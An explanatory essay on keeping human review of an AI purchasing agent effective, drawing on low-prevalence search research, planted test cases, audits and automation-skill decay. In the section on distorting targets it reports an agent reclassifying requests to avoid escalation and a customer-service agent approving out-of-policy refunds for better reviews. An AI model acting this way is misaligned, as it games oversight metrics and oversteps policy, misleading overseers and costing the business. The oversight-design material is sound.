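The most realistic test took place in a hospital's breast-screening service. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. With these added, about 1% of the cases in the service had cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the service. The setting changed along with the prevalence, but radiologists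 are unlikely to have tried harder in an experiment than with apparently real patients.

#### How far this applies to purchases

Managers read text under fixed headings, while these studies had people scan images. A packet with the line "Failed: preferred list" leaves managers less to search for. The effect also isn't universal, since *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, perhaps because the task was easy.

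Even a 10% error rate can be low enough for people to miss many of the errors. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people's miss rates can reach 40% when 10% of images or fewer contain a target. Each kind of mistake is also rarer than mistakes overall. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A manager who gets good at noticing late deliveries may therefore still overlook the one vendor a year whose bank details a fraudster has changed.

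*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that some misses in visual search happen because people get used to pressing the "nothing here" button and press it too soon. If managers approve too soon for the same reason, giving them a few seconds to undo an approval would be an easy fix.

### Planting cases with known answers

Airports already test their screeners during normal work. Many countries require *threat image projection*, in which software adds a picture of a weapon or explosive to the X-ray of a real bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly score falls below a standard must take more training, according to Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

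Planted cases may improve detection as well as measure it. Becker and colleagues had students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of 250 displays. Students found more of these Ts when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T and showed them where it was. In a second experiment, with two kinds of target, the improvement depended on how often the planted targets matched each kind. So planting purchases with late vendors will probably do little to help managers notice changed bank details.

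The benefit isn't certain in real work. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases didn't improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments in which bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped but also caused more false alarms. The main reason to plant purchases is therefore to measure what managers catch on an ordinary day, which planting does more directly than any other method.

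In the invented company, each manager could get one planted packet a day with a wrong recommendation among her 60 cases. At ninety seconds each, this takes six minutes a day across the four managers. After a month, each manager will have seen about 20 planted cases, which gives a margin of error of about 20 points around a 70% catch rate. After a quarter, the margin falls to about 12 points. The company should also plant some unusual cases with correct recommendations. Otherwise a manager could score perfectly by rejecting anything that looks odd.

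A test that begins with the packet misses errors that never reach a manager. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring the share of planted flaws that get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. To do this, the company can submit faulty requests at the start of the workflow and count how many become purchases. A faulty request that the agent approves by itself counts as a miss, even if a manager would have caught it.

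#### Consent and safeguards

Planted cases involve some deception, so the company should tell managers beforehand that the cases exist, what the results are for and who will see them. It doesn't have to say which cases are planted. All 14 radiologists in the hospital study had agreed in writing to take part, and none reported recognizing a planted case.

The hospital gave its planted patients fictitious names and kept their results out of the official records. Radiologists learned that a case was a test only when they tried to file a final abnormal report. The purchasing company likewise has to stop planted cases from triggering real orders or payments, and keep them out of its spending reports. It also needs someone to play the employee if a manager phones with a question, so that the manager doesn't waste a real vendor's time.

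Deciding whether to use the results in performance reviews is harder. If a manager loses her bonus over a missed test, she may start trying to spot the tests instead of the errors. It is better to start with a private explanation after each miss. If she keeps missing them, the first step should be to check her workload and the packet. Dan Leiva, an adviser quoted in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, makes a related point about authority, which is that people won't stop a process if they expect to be penalized for it.

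### Targets that distort the work

Once a measure becomes a target, people and agents can improve the number without improving the work. Oduya's agent did this when it reclassified requests to avoid escalation. TinyFish also cites a CNBC report on an IBM customer-service case in which an agent approved refunds outside policy to get better customer reviews.

Pan's *Defining Escalation Criteria That Actually Work in Human-AI Teams*, another post on tianpan.co, points out that a 5% escalation rate can be excellent or catastrophic, depending on which cases are escalated. The post recommends labeling each case afterwards as a necessary, unnecessary or missed escalation. This is more work than counting escalations, but it would have exposed the reclassified requests.

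Employees can also avoid review by splitting a purchase, such as by submitting two requests for $450 to get $900 of monitors. *Queue & AI* (2026) warns that a fixed threshold becomes a liability once adversaries learn which cases get little review, because they can keep their cases just below it. The company can compare the number of requests between $450 and $500 before and after it introduced the agent. It can also send managers a few randomly chosen requests under $500, so that no amount is certain to escape review.

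A target for managers' speed has a similar effect. Manager B meets a ninety-second target, and Manager A could beat it by skimming the doubtful vendors, where her time is most useful. Cigna rewarded the same behavior with its monthly scorecards. The company needs decision times to plan its staffing, but it shouldn't set individual managers a time target. If it judges managers at all, it should count both the errors they catch and the good purchases they reject.

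### Auditing the cases that the agent kept

None of the managers' figures can reveal a bad purchase that the agent approved alone. Someone has to check a sample of all the purchases it approved alone against the full file, preferably before seeing the agent's reasons.

Suppose the agent approves 12,000 purchases a month by itself, and an auditor checks 100 of them at random and finds three that it should have escalated or refused (figures invented). The best estimate is 360 such purchases a month, but with a sample this small the true number could be anywhere from about 120 to 1,000. If each purchase takes eight minutes to check, the audit takes about 13 hours. The auditor can also look at suspicious groups, such as requests that the agent reclassified, but should count those separately because including them would make the estimate too high.

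A simulation of errors in SNAP, the US food-assistance program, supports checking the cases that an AI system doesn't flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) compared reviewing only the cases that AI flagged with also giving the rest an ordinary review. When the simulated AI detected fewer errors, 17 jurisdictions reached the target error rate by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 did with both kinds of review. Even when the AI found every error it was able to detect, the numbers rose only to 21 and 27, because it couldn't detect some types of error at all.

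In the simulation, flagged cases got no further review after the first reviewer, so any error that reviewer failed to correct remained. The purchasing company should therefore also audit a sample of the managers' approvals.

### Harder cases and less practice

The results of these checks go out of date as the agent improves. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the remaining work harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. The operator then has to watch a system that usually works, which people do poorly over long periods, and take over when something unusual happens. Because skills fade without use, the operator is out of practice when the work is hardest. A very reliable system may therefore need the greatest investment in training.

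Bainbridge was writing about industrial plants, but people make similar observations about AI agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that oversight has become harder as AI systems have become more capable. In TechTarget's article, the analyst Fern Halper says that junior staff are losing the routine work that would teach them to resolve complex exceptions. These are arguments, not measurements, although the mechanism is easy to see in the purchase example.

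Suppose that 144 of the 240 daily cases are repeat orders that take 50 seconds each, and 96 involve vendors off the preferred list and take 150 seconds each. The average is 90 seconds, and the total is six hours. After the model improves, the company lets the agent approve repeat orders alone. The managers' cases fall by 60%, but their work falls by only a third, to four hours. If the company keeps its budget of 90 seconds per case, the managers will have 144 minutes for work that takes 240.

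Errors also become rarer. If the new agent's recommendations are wrong 2% of the time, each manager will see about one wrong recommendation every two days. The low-prevalence effect suggests she will catch a smaller share of them. She will also see fewer ordinary purchases, so she may find it harder to recognize an odd one.

The company therefore has to reset the time budget whenever the agent takes over a type of case, and measure decision time again on the cases that remain. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends scheduled practice without the machine, and periodic tests of how many planted faults reviewers catch unaided. A better packet won't restore the managers' unaided accuracy if it falls. If each of the four managers decides one full case a week from the original records, at eight minutes each, the practice takes 32 minutes a week in total.

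### A schedule for reviewing the handoff

A reasonable schedule for the purchasing company might be (frequencies and thresholds invented):

| How often | What to review | What it may lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | Median decision time by type of case, queue length and unanswered cases | Fewer cases or another reviewer |
| Weekly | Each planted case that a manager missed | A private explanation, or a clearer packet if several managers missed it |
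| Weekly | Requests just under $500, and requests that the agent reclassified | A change to the escalation rule |
| Monthly | Catch rate for all four managers together, and agreement compared with the agent's error rate | A new test of the packet |
| Monthly | Random audits of the agent's own approvals and of the managers' decisions | Different thresholds, or repairs to the data |
| Quarterly | Each manager's catch rate, wrongly rejected purchases and unaided accuracy | Training, or a new time budget |

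Four managers see only 20 planted cases in a week, which is too few to show a trend. The weekly figures are still useful for finding a confusing packet while people remember it.

The company should interview managers again, and repeat the request trial on new closed cases, if:

- managers open the full record in more than one in five cases of any type
- two managers report the same missing item in one month
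- the company starts buying something new, or changes a policy that managers have to interpret
- a new model changes which cases managers receive
- the catch rate falls for one type of purchase but holds steady for the others.

A fall across every type of purchase more likely comes from workload or habit, so the company should check the queue and how many approvals each manager gives in a row before asking her again what information she needs.
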